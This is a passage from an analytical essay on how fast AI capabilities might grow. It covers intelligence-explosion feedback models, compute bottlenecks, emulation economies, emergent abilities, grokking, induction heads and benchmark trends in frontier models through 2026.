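Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because a fixed amount of hardware limits what software can achieve. How powerful AI becomes depends heavily on how far away this limit is. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated the distance in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, partly from interviews about how much more efficient than a brain software could become. One author later agreed with a critic that their range should have been much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

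Hardware would probably not stay constant either. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also considers feedback from designing better chips and producing more of them. These loops should be slower, since factories take time to build, but they could continue after software improvements run out.

### Would research run short of computing power?

AI researchers have to run experiments, and experiments need computing power. If a laboratory suddenly had a million automated researchers but no additional chips, many of the researchers might have nothing useful to do while they waited for results.

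Economists often describe such limits with this formula:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and α is the weight on computing power. The value of ρ determines how easily thinking can replace computing. If ρ is negative, there is a maximum pace that no amount of thinking can exceed. With K = 1 and α = 0.5, that maximum is

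2^(−1/ρ) times the current pace

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit AI progress to about six times its current pace. It expected a software explosion to end early in that case. At ρ = −0.2 the maximum is 32 times the current pace, and at ρ = −0.1 it is 1,024 times.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson disputes the use of manufacturing data. The data typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas an explosion would increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, rather than of making them cleverer or faster. Researchers can also reorganise their work to use less computing power, by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early or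 looking for improvements that need no large experiments.

Davidson's best argument is that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that better algorithms don't reduce the number of chips these need in the same way. Davidson answers that for ten years the largest models have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving.

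This is good evidence that researchers can manage with fewer large experiments. But the number of researchers and total computing power also grew over those ten years, which could have hidden a bottleneck.

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a maximum below ten times the current pace implausible. He is therefore using a judgement about the answer to choose the input. Still, the manufacturing figure has an odd consequence. Suppose a laboratory had today's chips but only one slow researcher. With that laboratory as the baseline, the same formula would imply that unlimited genius could make it only six times faster, yet real laboratories with the same chips already exceed that limit by a wide margin. The result depends heavily on whether today's mix of people and chips is a sensible starting point.

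He estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion despite these bottlenecks. He defined a software explosion as a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training computation, achieved in less than a year and without new hardware.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for direct evidence from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a laboratory needed the two in fairly fixed proportions, it should have spent a growing share of its budget on researchers, but this didn't happen. That suggests thinking and computing can replace each other. However, the largest experiments became more expensive, and laboratories spent a larger share on computing. If these experiments are the input that matters, the data suggest the opposite.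 Davidson and the sceptics disagree about whether they are, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Bottlenecks can prevent an explosion even if research has no maximum pace. A forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) describes a model in which computing power gets about two-thirds of the weight in research and thinking gets one-third. Doubling thinking multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of only 26%. This weighting cuts the effective r to a third of its original value, which puts it below 1 on their estimates. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. We would learn much more from this than from another analysis of historical data.

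Some algorithms are also useful only at large scale. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Improving it further to 1,000 achieves nothing until the developer gets more chips. An automated laboratory could then have excellent algorithms for future computers while its current AI barely improved.

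### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the steps in the loop, without assuming a particular formula for research. The first factor is the return to research, meaning the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The second is how much research effort rises when AI improves, and the third is how much AI improves when algorithms do. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1.

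They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They estimate the third factor at about 6.5. The condition is therefore

1 × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

or a gain of about 15% for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than the older one did.

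For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made programmers more productive at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration".

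The 9% figure is probably too high. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. (Two of the paper's nine contributors work at METR.) Human work is also only part of AI research. If it has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in human productivity raises total research effort by about 59%, or 3% a point instead of 9%.

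But the 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. One estimate the paper cites is ten times, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7%. Under the most favourable assumptions on both sides, the loop is therefore already just strong enough. The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase, since AI seems to help researchers more with each generation.

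In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two contributors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is better evidence that recursive self-improvement does not yet dominate AI progress than that it won't soon.

Other figures show that AI is doing much more research work, but it is hard to tell how much this has sped up research. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though this could partly reflect longer or less valuable code. Anthropic also compared AI and human choices of the next research step. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison is more relevant,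 because choosing good experiments is one of the skills for which research might still need people.

At OpenAI, the share of research computing power that went to AI coding work grew a hundredfold in six months. A chart from the company, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over 250 working days. These figures suggest that researchers find the agents valuable, but they measure research inputs rather than output.

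### Why an acceleration might stop

AI may speed up some parts of AI research but not others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it a thousand times cheaper than the original cuts the total only to about $50 million. Progress is fast for a while and then almost stops, unless AI learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely.

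Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples within its reach but leaves the higher ones. Similarly, an AI that finds a hundred improvements in its first week may find few in its second, so a short burst of results is not enough to show that a self-improvement loop is under way. A taller robot would reach more apples, so the important question is how much further each new generation of AI can reach than the last.

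AI might also improve rapidly only at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of the work of optimising algorithms, and slowly at messier work. Self-improvement could then be fast inside AI companies without producing superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires exceeding people in virtually all domains. Progress on checkable tasks might eventually spread to the rest, for example if an AI discovered how to learn new skills from very little data.

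In August 2025, METR surveyed forecasters on whether the growth rate of effective computation, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting.

### An economy of copied workers

Emulations could create a feedback loop even if none of them were smarter than the person they were copied from. In Robin Hanson's account, the economy would manufacture workers as it does machines. An employer who needed another engineer could copy an existing one and pay for the hardware and electricity, and competition between copies would push wages down towards that cost.

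A standard growth model shows why this matters:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers. In a human economy, investors can double K quickly but not L, so output rises by only 26%. With emulations, they can double both, so output doubles. If the economy can build enough factories and computers in a year to double its stock, its output can double every year, even if nobody invents anything.

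Copying alone produces fast exponential growth. The growth rate keeps rising only if the additional workers also improve technology more quickly than ideas become harder to find, which again depends on how λ compares with β. Land, energy and raw materials could slow growth, since emulations can't copy them.

In Hanson's scenario, the growth rate of the world economy would rise abruptly, but its size would not necessarily jump. If the first emulations cost slightly less than the people they replace, output starts at about its old level and then grows much faster. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, the level itself jumped thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend.

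In 2010 Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A firm could train one emulation for several years and then make a thousand trained copies. If the copies also trusted each other and shared goals, the firm would have less need for contracts, supervision and rewards.

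Such an organisation might be unusually good at research, but copies of one scientist would tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. In the growth model, better cooperation would raise λ and duplicated thinking would lower it, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. Copying many different scientists would reduce the duplication, but some of the trust would be lost.

### When the feedback starts

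Human-designed AI starts to help with research long before it can do all of it, but the speedup can stay small for a long time even if AI does a large share of the work. If AI does half the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so automating the last few tasks adds the most speed. If AI suddenly became good at a skill that every project had still needed people for, research could speed up abruptly, at least until computing power ran short.

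An incomplete emulation does no research, so the loop that Hanson and Shulman describe can't start until the first human emulation works. Its initial strength depends on how many copies the available hardware can run. Suppose 1,000 human scientists are improving emulation software, each copy is as productive as one of them, and λ is 0.6. One copy speeds up progress by about 0.06%, a thousand copies speed it up by about 52%, and a million make it about 63 times as fast.

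A large hardware overhang could therefore start the feedback within days. Software quality would still improve continuously, but the rate of improvement would jump. If the first emulation instead needed a billion-dollar computer, humans would do nearly all the research until the price fell substantially.

This calculation assumes that only people were doing the research beforehand. AI that helps trace neurons or design microscopes can speed up emulation research well before any emulation exists. If AI were already doing the work of a million emulation researchers when the first emulation succeeded, a thousand copied scientists would add only 0.1% to the research effort.

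## Experiments on sudden skills in neural networks

Growth models treat the quality of AI software as one quantity that rises smoothly, but individual skills often don't appear to improve that way. Neural networks may fail at a task through a long stretch of training, or over a wide range of sizes, and then do it well. Researchers can produce these thresholds in the laboratory and move them by changing the network, the data or the scoring. They can't run such experiments on historical technologies such as steamships.

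### Abilities that appear with scale

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its average prediction error, called the loss, falls predictably as developers add computation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to break this pattern. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

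Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, across several orders of magnitude of training computation. The version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, did far better than chance. LaMDA, another family of language models, needed 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations to do the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

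Results on a test called Word in Context show how misleading an apparent threshold can be. GPT-3 failed the test even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the basic design was at fault and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed with the same kind of design as GPT-3 and 540 billion parameters. However, the next smaller PaLM had used only about a tenth of the computation, and nobody had tested a model in between, so the apparent jump could have been a fairly gradual rise.

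### How scoring creates a jump

Wei and colleagues noted that all-or-nothing scoring might hide steady improvement. On six of their tasks, small models assigned a higher probability to the right answer as model size increased, even while their scores stayed near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring was the main reason skills seemed to appear suddenly.

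The arithmetic is the same as for an emulation that works only if every feature is right. If an answer takes ten steps, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, then

chance of full credit = p^10

This gives 11% at p = 0.80, 35% at p = 0.90 and 82% at p = 0.98. From p = 0.80 to p = 0.98, the score rises more than sevenfold, although accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter.

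Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in skill come from how the skill is measured, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers but scored them by how many symbols would need correcting, instead of by whether the whole answer was right. Under the new score, performance rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping. With more test questions, they also found that the small models' accuracy on whole answers was above zero. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

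More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives full marks or none for a multiple-choice answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

The arithmetic explains long answers better than multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick an option. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also shows that a smooth score can improve when the model's ability does not. It discusses the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives to each option are from the right answer, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each equally likely to be right, a model that always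 puts 100% on the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that puts 25% on every option gets 0.75. The second model's error is half as large, but neither model does better than chance.

That paper also proposes defining emergence by loss instead of model size. In a passage quoted by *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), it concludes that abilities appear when the loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains even with continuous scores. So the scoring critique accounts for much of the early evidence, but probably not all of it.

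### When the task itself is all-or-nothing

Some real tasks give no partial credit either. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For someone who needs a working program, the jump in success is real even if the model's accuracy on each line improved gradually.

This effect is steep, but longer tasks do not make it steeper:

| Ten-step task: error per step | Success | Hundred-step task: error per step | Success |
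|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 2% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 0.25% | 78% |

The longer task requires an error rate ten times lower, so success comes later. But in both cases, halving the error rate three times takes the system from usually failing to usually succeeding. If the error rate halves every year, that takes three years, which is fast but continuous progress.

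The calculation would fail if a system learned to find and repair its own mistakes. Errors would no longer accumulate in the same way, and success rates could rise on many long tasks at once. If the system gained that skill suddenly, all-or-nothing tasks would amplify the jump in performance.

### Grokking

Changing how performance is scored cannot explain every sudden improvement. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all division problems modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.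 They named this delayed improvement grokking.

The delay depends heavily on the training conditions. In a related task with 25% to 30% of the problems available for training, removing another 1% raised the median time to success by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, performance on new problems followed performance on the training problems much more closely. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally occur, and removed it from arithmetic. Grokking is therefore a poor guide to how suddenly networks normally learn.

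Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside the network before the leap. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The finished network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and converts the sum back into a number. Because angles repeat after a full circle, sums of 113 or more wrap around as modular addition requires. The network does this at five frequencies, meaning that the numbers go round the circle at five different speeds.

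Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to measure how much of the mechanism earlier versions of the network had built. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the mechanism for adding angles, with no visible gain on new problems. Its performance on new problems improved between 9,400 and 14,000, as it lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's numbers, favoured the new mechanism because it needed smaller ones.

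The leap in performance therefore came after the network had learned most of what it needed. This is strong evidence that smooth progress can be hidden, but it doesn't help much with forecasting. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they had no way to predict when the leap would come. Someone watching only the test results would have seen almost no change for thousands of passes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that tests of a partly trained model give limited assurance about the finished one.

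### Induction heads

Ordinary language models also go through a sudden change early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned Marie Kowalski, the head makes "Kowalski" more likely when "Marie" appears again, even if the name was not in the model's training data.

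Finding what followed a token the last time it appeared takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records which token came before each token, and the later head searches these records for the current token. The later head can't work until the earlier one does, which makes this a small example of a skill that appears only once its last component is in place. Transformers with only one layer never go through this sudden change.

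Olsson and colleagues measured how well a model uses context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models of every size with at least two layers, most of the improvement on this measure came in one short period, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational.

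*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduced the change in a controlled task, where the loss suddenly fell almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. Heads in the first layer had already helped a little in other ways before that, so they were of some use even without the later part.

Researchers can now partly predict when induction heads will form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the training needed before they form grows with the square of the text's length, so texts twice as long take four times the training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the timing depends on how many examples the model sees per training step, but not on the model's size. These results let researchers forecast a jump, though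 for a mechanism they already understood unusually well.

### Luck and training settings

Developers usually train only one model of each size, so they can easily mistake a lucky run for an effect of scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

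Suppose a failed run scores 5% and a successful one 95%. If a larger network raises the share of successful runs from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 41% to 59%. But the most common score goes from 5% to 95%, and a developer who trains one network of each size may well see a similar jump. Zhao and colleagues still found the split between failed and successful runs when they replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one, so the scoring effect does not explain it.

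The experiments also showed a true threshold. Successful runs first appeared when the network had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads in each layer. Below that size, more runs would not have produced a success. Larger networks were needed before most runs succeeded, so a single series of models can jump at a size well above the minimum.

They also reset the last layers of a language model with 500 million parameters in 80 different ways, then retrained it on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs learned to answer with a letter, as required, and others scored near zero. All the runs of a model three times as large learned to do this. This experiment is closer to real systems, but answering with a letter is a much simpler skill than physics or law.

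If important skills behave the same way, a surprising leap between two generations of frontier models could partly be luck. The chance that a training run produces a given skill might have been rising steadily for years, but no developer can afford to train its largest model a hundred times to find out.

The learning rate, which scales each training step, can determine whether a change looks sudden. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model with 360 million parameters whose response to one sentence changed gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 and jumped at 0.00003. The experiment lasted only 50 steps. Jumps on this scale matter to the public only if they separate one released model from the next.

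### Rewards and early warnings

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes models shifting from following procedures to planning strategically under this kind of training. One reason to expect some jumps is that a model rewarded only for correct final answers has nothing to learn from until it gets one right.

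If a model makes 64 attempts at the ten-step problem, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 0.7% at 40% accuracy per step, 47% at 63% accuracy, and over 99.9% at 80% accuracy. In the middle of that range, the model goes from almost never earning a reward to earning one regularly, and learning can speed up sharply. All-or-nothing scoring then changes the model itself, not just how its progress looks. Developers can soften the effect by starting with easier problems or rewarding correct steps, but they can't do this for a skill they haven't thought to train.

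*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) proposes a way to predict when models will gain a skill. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on one task, brings out the skill in weaker models than would otherwise show it, and more fine-tuning data brings it out in still weaker ones. Researchers can use this pattern to estimate when a future model will have the skill without fine-tuning. They must already have a test for the skill, so the method can't predict skills that nobody has thought of.

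Another possible warning is a temporary decline in performance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that small models made more errors during a transition than in the 100 passes before it, and suggested using this as an alarm. That would be useful if such declines were rare at other times, since otherwise most alarms would be false.

### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

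Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how loss could fall smoothly even if a network learns every skill suddenly. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, that networks learn the most frequently used pieces first, and that use falls off as a power law. The share of predictions that need the k-th piece is proportional to

1 / k^(1 + α)

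After a network has learned n pieces, its remaining avoidable loss is roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

With α = 0.4, learning the 101st skill removes about 0.4% of the remaining avoidable loss, and learning the 1,001st removes about 0.04%. The predictions that need a given skill still improve all at once, but the total loss barely changes.

One experiment trained a network on 500 small artificial tasks, some far more frequent than others. In each task, the network had to learn which three bits in a string of 100 mattered and say whether an odd number of them were ones. On every task, it made no progress for a while and then improved quickly. Because this happened at different times for different tasks, the overall loss fell smoothly.

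Real language fits the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues examined about 10 million tokens using models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They suggest that those tokens depend on several skills. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small jumps can approximate any gradual curve. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the assumed power law but suggests that networks learn the pieces gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

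The overall loss stays smooth only if no single skill accounts for much of it and skills arrive at different times. Induction heads are a partial exception, because this one mechanism helps with almost any text and the change is visible in the overall loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a study by Lu and colleagues, which concluded that many supposedly emergent abilities are really in-context learning (the use of information and examples in the prompt) combined with memory and knowledge of language. If many tests depend on one skill, a jump in that skill could produce jumps on all of them.

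Loss also weights a skill by how often text requires it, which can differ greatly from the skill's value. Noticing a mistake in a long plan may rarely help predict the next token but be essential for running a project. If a system has every other skill the project needs, learning this one has the same effect as the new frame press in the bicycle factory.

General capability can thus improve smoothly even if single skills often jump, and smooth progress is more likely when there are thousands of skills. A large jump in general capability would need a skill that many others depend on and that developers had not already been improving under another name. But these experiments all use known kinds of network, so they can't rule out a jump from a missing algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects.

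### Innovations that pay off at large scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) examined the same kind of gain for whole designs, estimating that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find where this gain came from by removing innovations from small transformers. The innovations they tested reduced computation less than tenfold in total, and they estimated that others in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten.

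Most of the missing gain could come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for language. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher level. Extending this trend to the computing power of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text gives a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two innovations account for 88% of the total reconstructed gain of 3,360 times, measured on a logarithmic scale.

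This striking result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error at 2023 scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for gains that grow with scale in historical data and found them negligible. Cunningham and colleagues say research has conclusively shown that algorithmic progress is biased towards large scale, but Gundlach and colleagues' evidence only makes this plausible.

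If they are right, a few large ideas produced much of the progress, which fits the argument for decisive insights. But the benefit of the transformer grew as developers bought more hardware, so it did not arrive all at once. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2023, a 352-fold gain would have come in one step. At the reconstructed average pace of 2.1-fold a year, that is about 8 years of progress, just short of AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. But that average includes the transformer. All the other gains come to only about 9.5-fold in eleven years, and at that slower pace the same step would equal nearly 29 years of progress.

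The result also affects estimates of how quickly AI could improve its own software. A recent kind of transformer seems to gain 63% in efficiency over an LSTM every year, simply because developers use more computation, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Estimates of r that credit such gains to research may therefore be too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if gains depend on scale, better algorithms could achieve much more at a fixed budget when that budget is large. An automated laboratory that started with far more hardware than today's laboratories have might therefore have more room to improve.

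Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who try ideas on small models first would reject them. Something like this has already happened with training models to follow written instructions. Wei and colleagues describe experiments in which this training harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only when training used about 10^23 operations. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

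## Capability measurements of frontier AI since 2023

A small network in a laboratory can go from failing at a task to mastering it within one training run, but the public sees only the models that companies release. Researchers have now tested enough released models to apply AI Impacts' years-of-progress measure to the frontier, meaning the best model available at each date.

### The change of pace in 2024

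Few tests stay useful for long, because a test that was hard for the best models of 2023 is usually too easy for today's. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this problem by combining results from more than 50 tests. Epoch AI uses an S-shaped curve for each test to convert a model's general ability into an expected score, which lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

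In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later, so the frontier had been rising by about 3.0 points a year. In September 2024, only 84 days after that, OpenAI released o1-mini, which scores 136.6. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. By AI Impacts' formula, it was early by

(136.6 − 130.0) / 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.0 years

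That is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the result depends on which earlier models set the trend:

| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-mini early by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's line through ten record models without reasoning | 6.4 | 8 months |

The rows differ so much because the frontier hardly moved in GPT-4's first year and then rose 3.5 points in under four months. Even small gains look large compared with such a slow year. GPT-4 Turbo gained only 1.1 points in April 2024, but that put it three years ahead of the previous year's pace. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 121 to 130. If its true score were 129.2, o1-mini would count as ten years early. Epoch AI's line is probably the best guide because it depends less on any one score, although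 it includes some models released after o1-mini.

GPT-4 may have been a bigger step. It scores 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a relative of the model behind the original ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024, so 13 points would represent about a year and a half of progress. This is only a rough guess, because the public index has no scores for models from before 2023. The Decoder calls GPT-4 an outlier at launch and describes later jumps as more frequent but smaller.

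The larger change in 2024 was in the rate of progress. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's measure of task length to October 2024. Its later analysis separates reasoning models from the rest, and estimates that the index rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Epoch AI also fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and a pair of separate straight lines predicted those three best. A hyperbola, which would have suggested continually accelerating progress, predicted them less accurately.

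A lasting change in the rate of progress can matter more than a single jump. If the frontier had followed the trend of models without reasoning, it would have reached about 146 by November 2026. The actual record was 174, more than four years ahead of that trend, although no single step in between advanced the frontier by nearly that much.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its score is now 169, and the trend for reasoning models predicted 165.3 for that date. The trend rises 14 points a year, so Astra was about three months ahead of it.

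The next record was further above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. The trend predicted about 168 for that date and would have reached 174 roughly five months later. The score was also just above the range in which Epoch AI had expected 90% of results to fall. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart call the jump notable but add that it is "just one data point".

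Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the new method to give better-justified margins of error. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but one point would be enough to bring Fable 5.2 back inside the expected range. If the next two or three records are also well above the old line, it will be much clearer that the pace has changed again.

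Neither model comes close to a ten-year jump, which would require a single model to gain 140 points on this index. Almost no model could do that, since only about 120 points separate Fable 5.2 from the weakest model in Epoch AI's data, a small chatbot from April 2023 that scores 54. It is more useful to ask how many months ahead of trend a model is and whether its successors stay ahead.

There is also a dispute about what a point on the index means. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval, so a straight line on the index need not mean steady growth in what models can do. The index alone therefore can't rule out hidden jumps in progress, though this objection is not evidence that there were any.

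### Tests that start near zero

Progress on individual tests looks far more abrupt. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score in the test's first months was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July 2026, and Astra 62.7% in September. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the foundation called Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

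The results look different when measured in years of progress. If the trend from March to July was linear, scores were rising by about 89 percentage points a year, and Astra was three months early. If it was exponential, scores were doubling about every three weeks, and Astra was almost three weeks late. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both extrapolate from only four months of data. Opus 5's leap was more surprising, but it can't be measured in years of progress because there was no earlier trend to compare it with.

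An S-shaped curve can produce this pattern even when general ability rises steadily. Suppose a model's expected score on some test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (index − 160)))

A model at 155 on the index would score 8%, one at 160 would score 50%, and one at 165 would score 92%. At 14 points a year, the frontier crosses that range in under nine months. Before the frontier reaches 155, a researcher who looked only at this test would see scores close to zero and might conclude that models were not improving.

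Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took a little longer to rise. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for September 2026. Progress on video games can be just as fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October issue of the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

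A test can hide a real jump in capability when scores are already close to the maximum. A model that could solve mathematics problems ten times harder than Astra can would score at most two percentage points higher on Tier 4. Scores that start near zero have a related problem, because they can hide the progress that came before an apparent jump.

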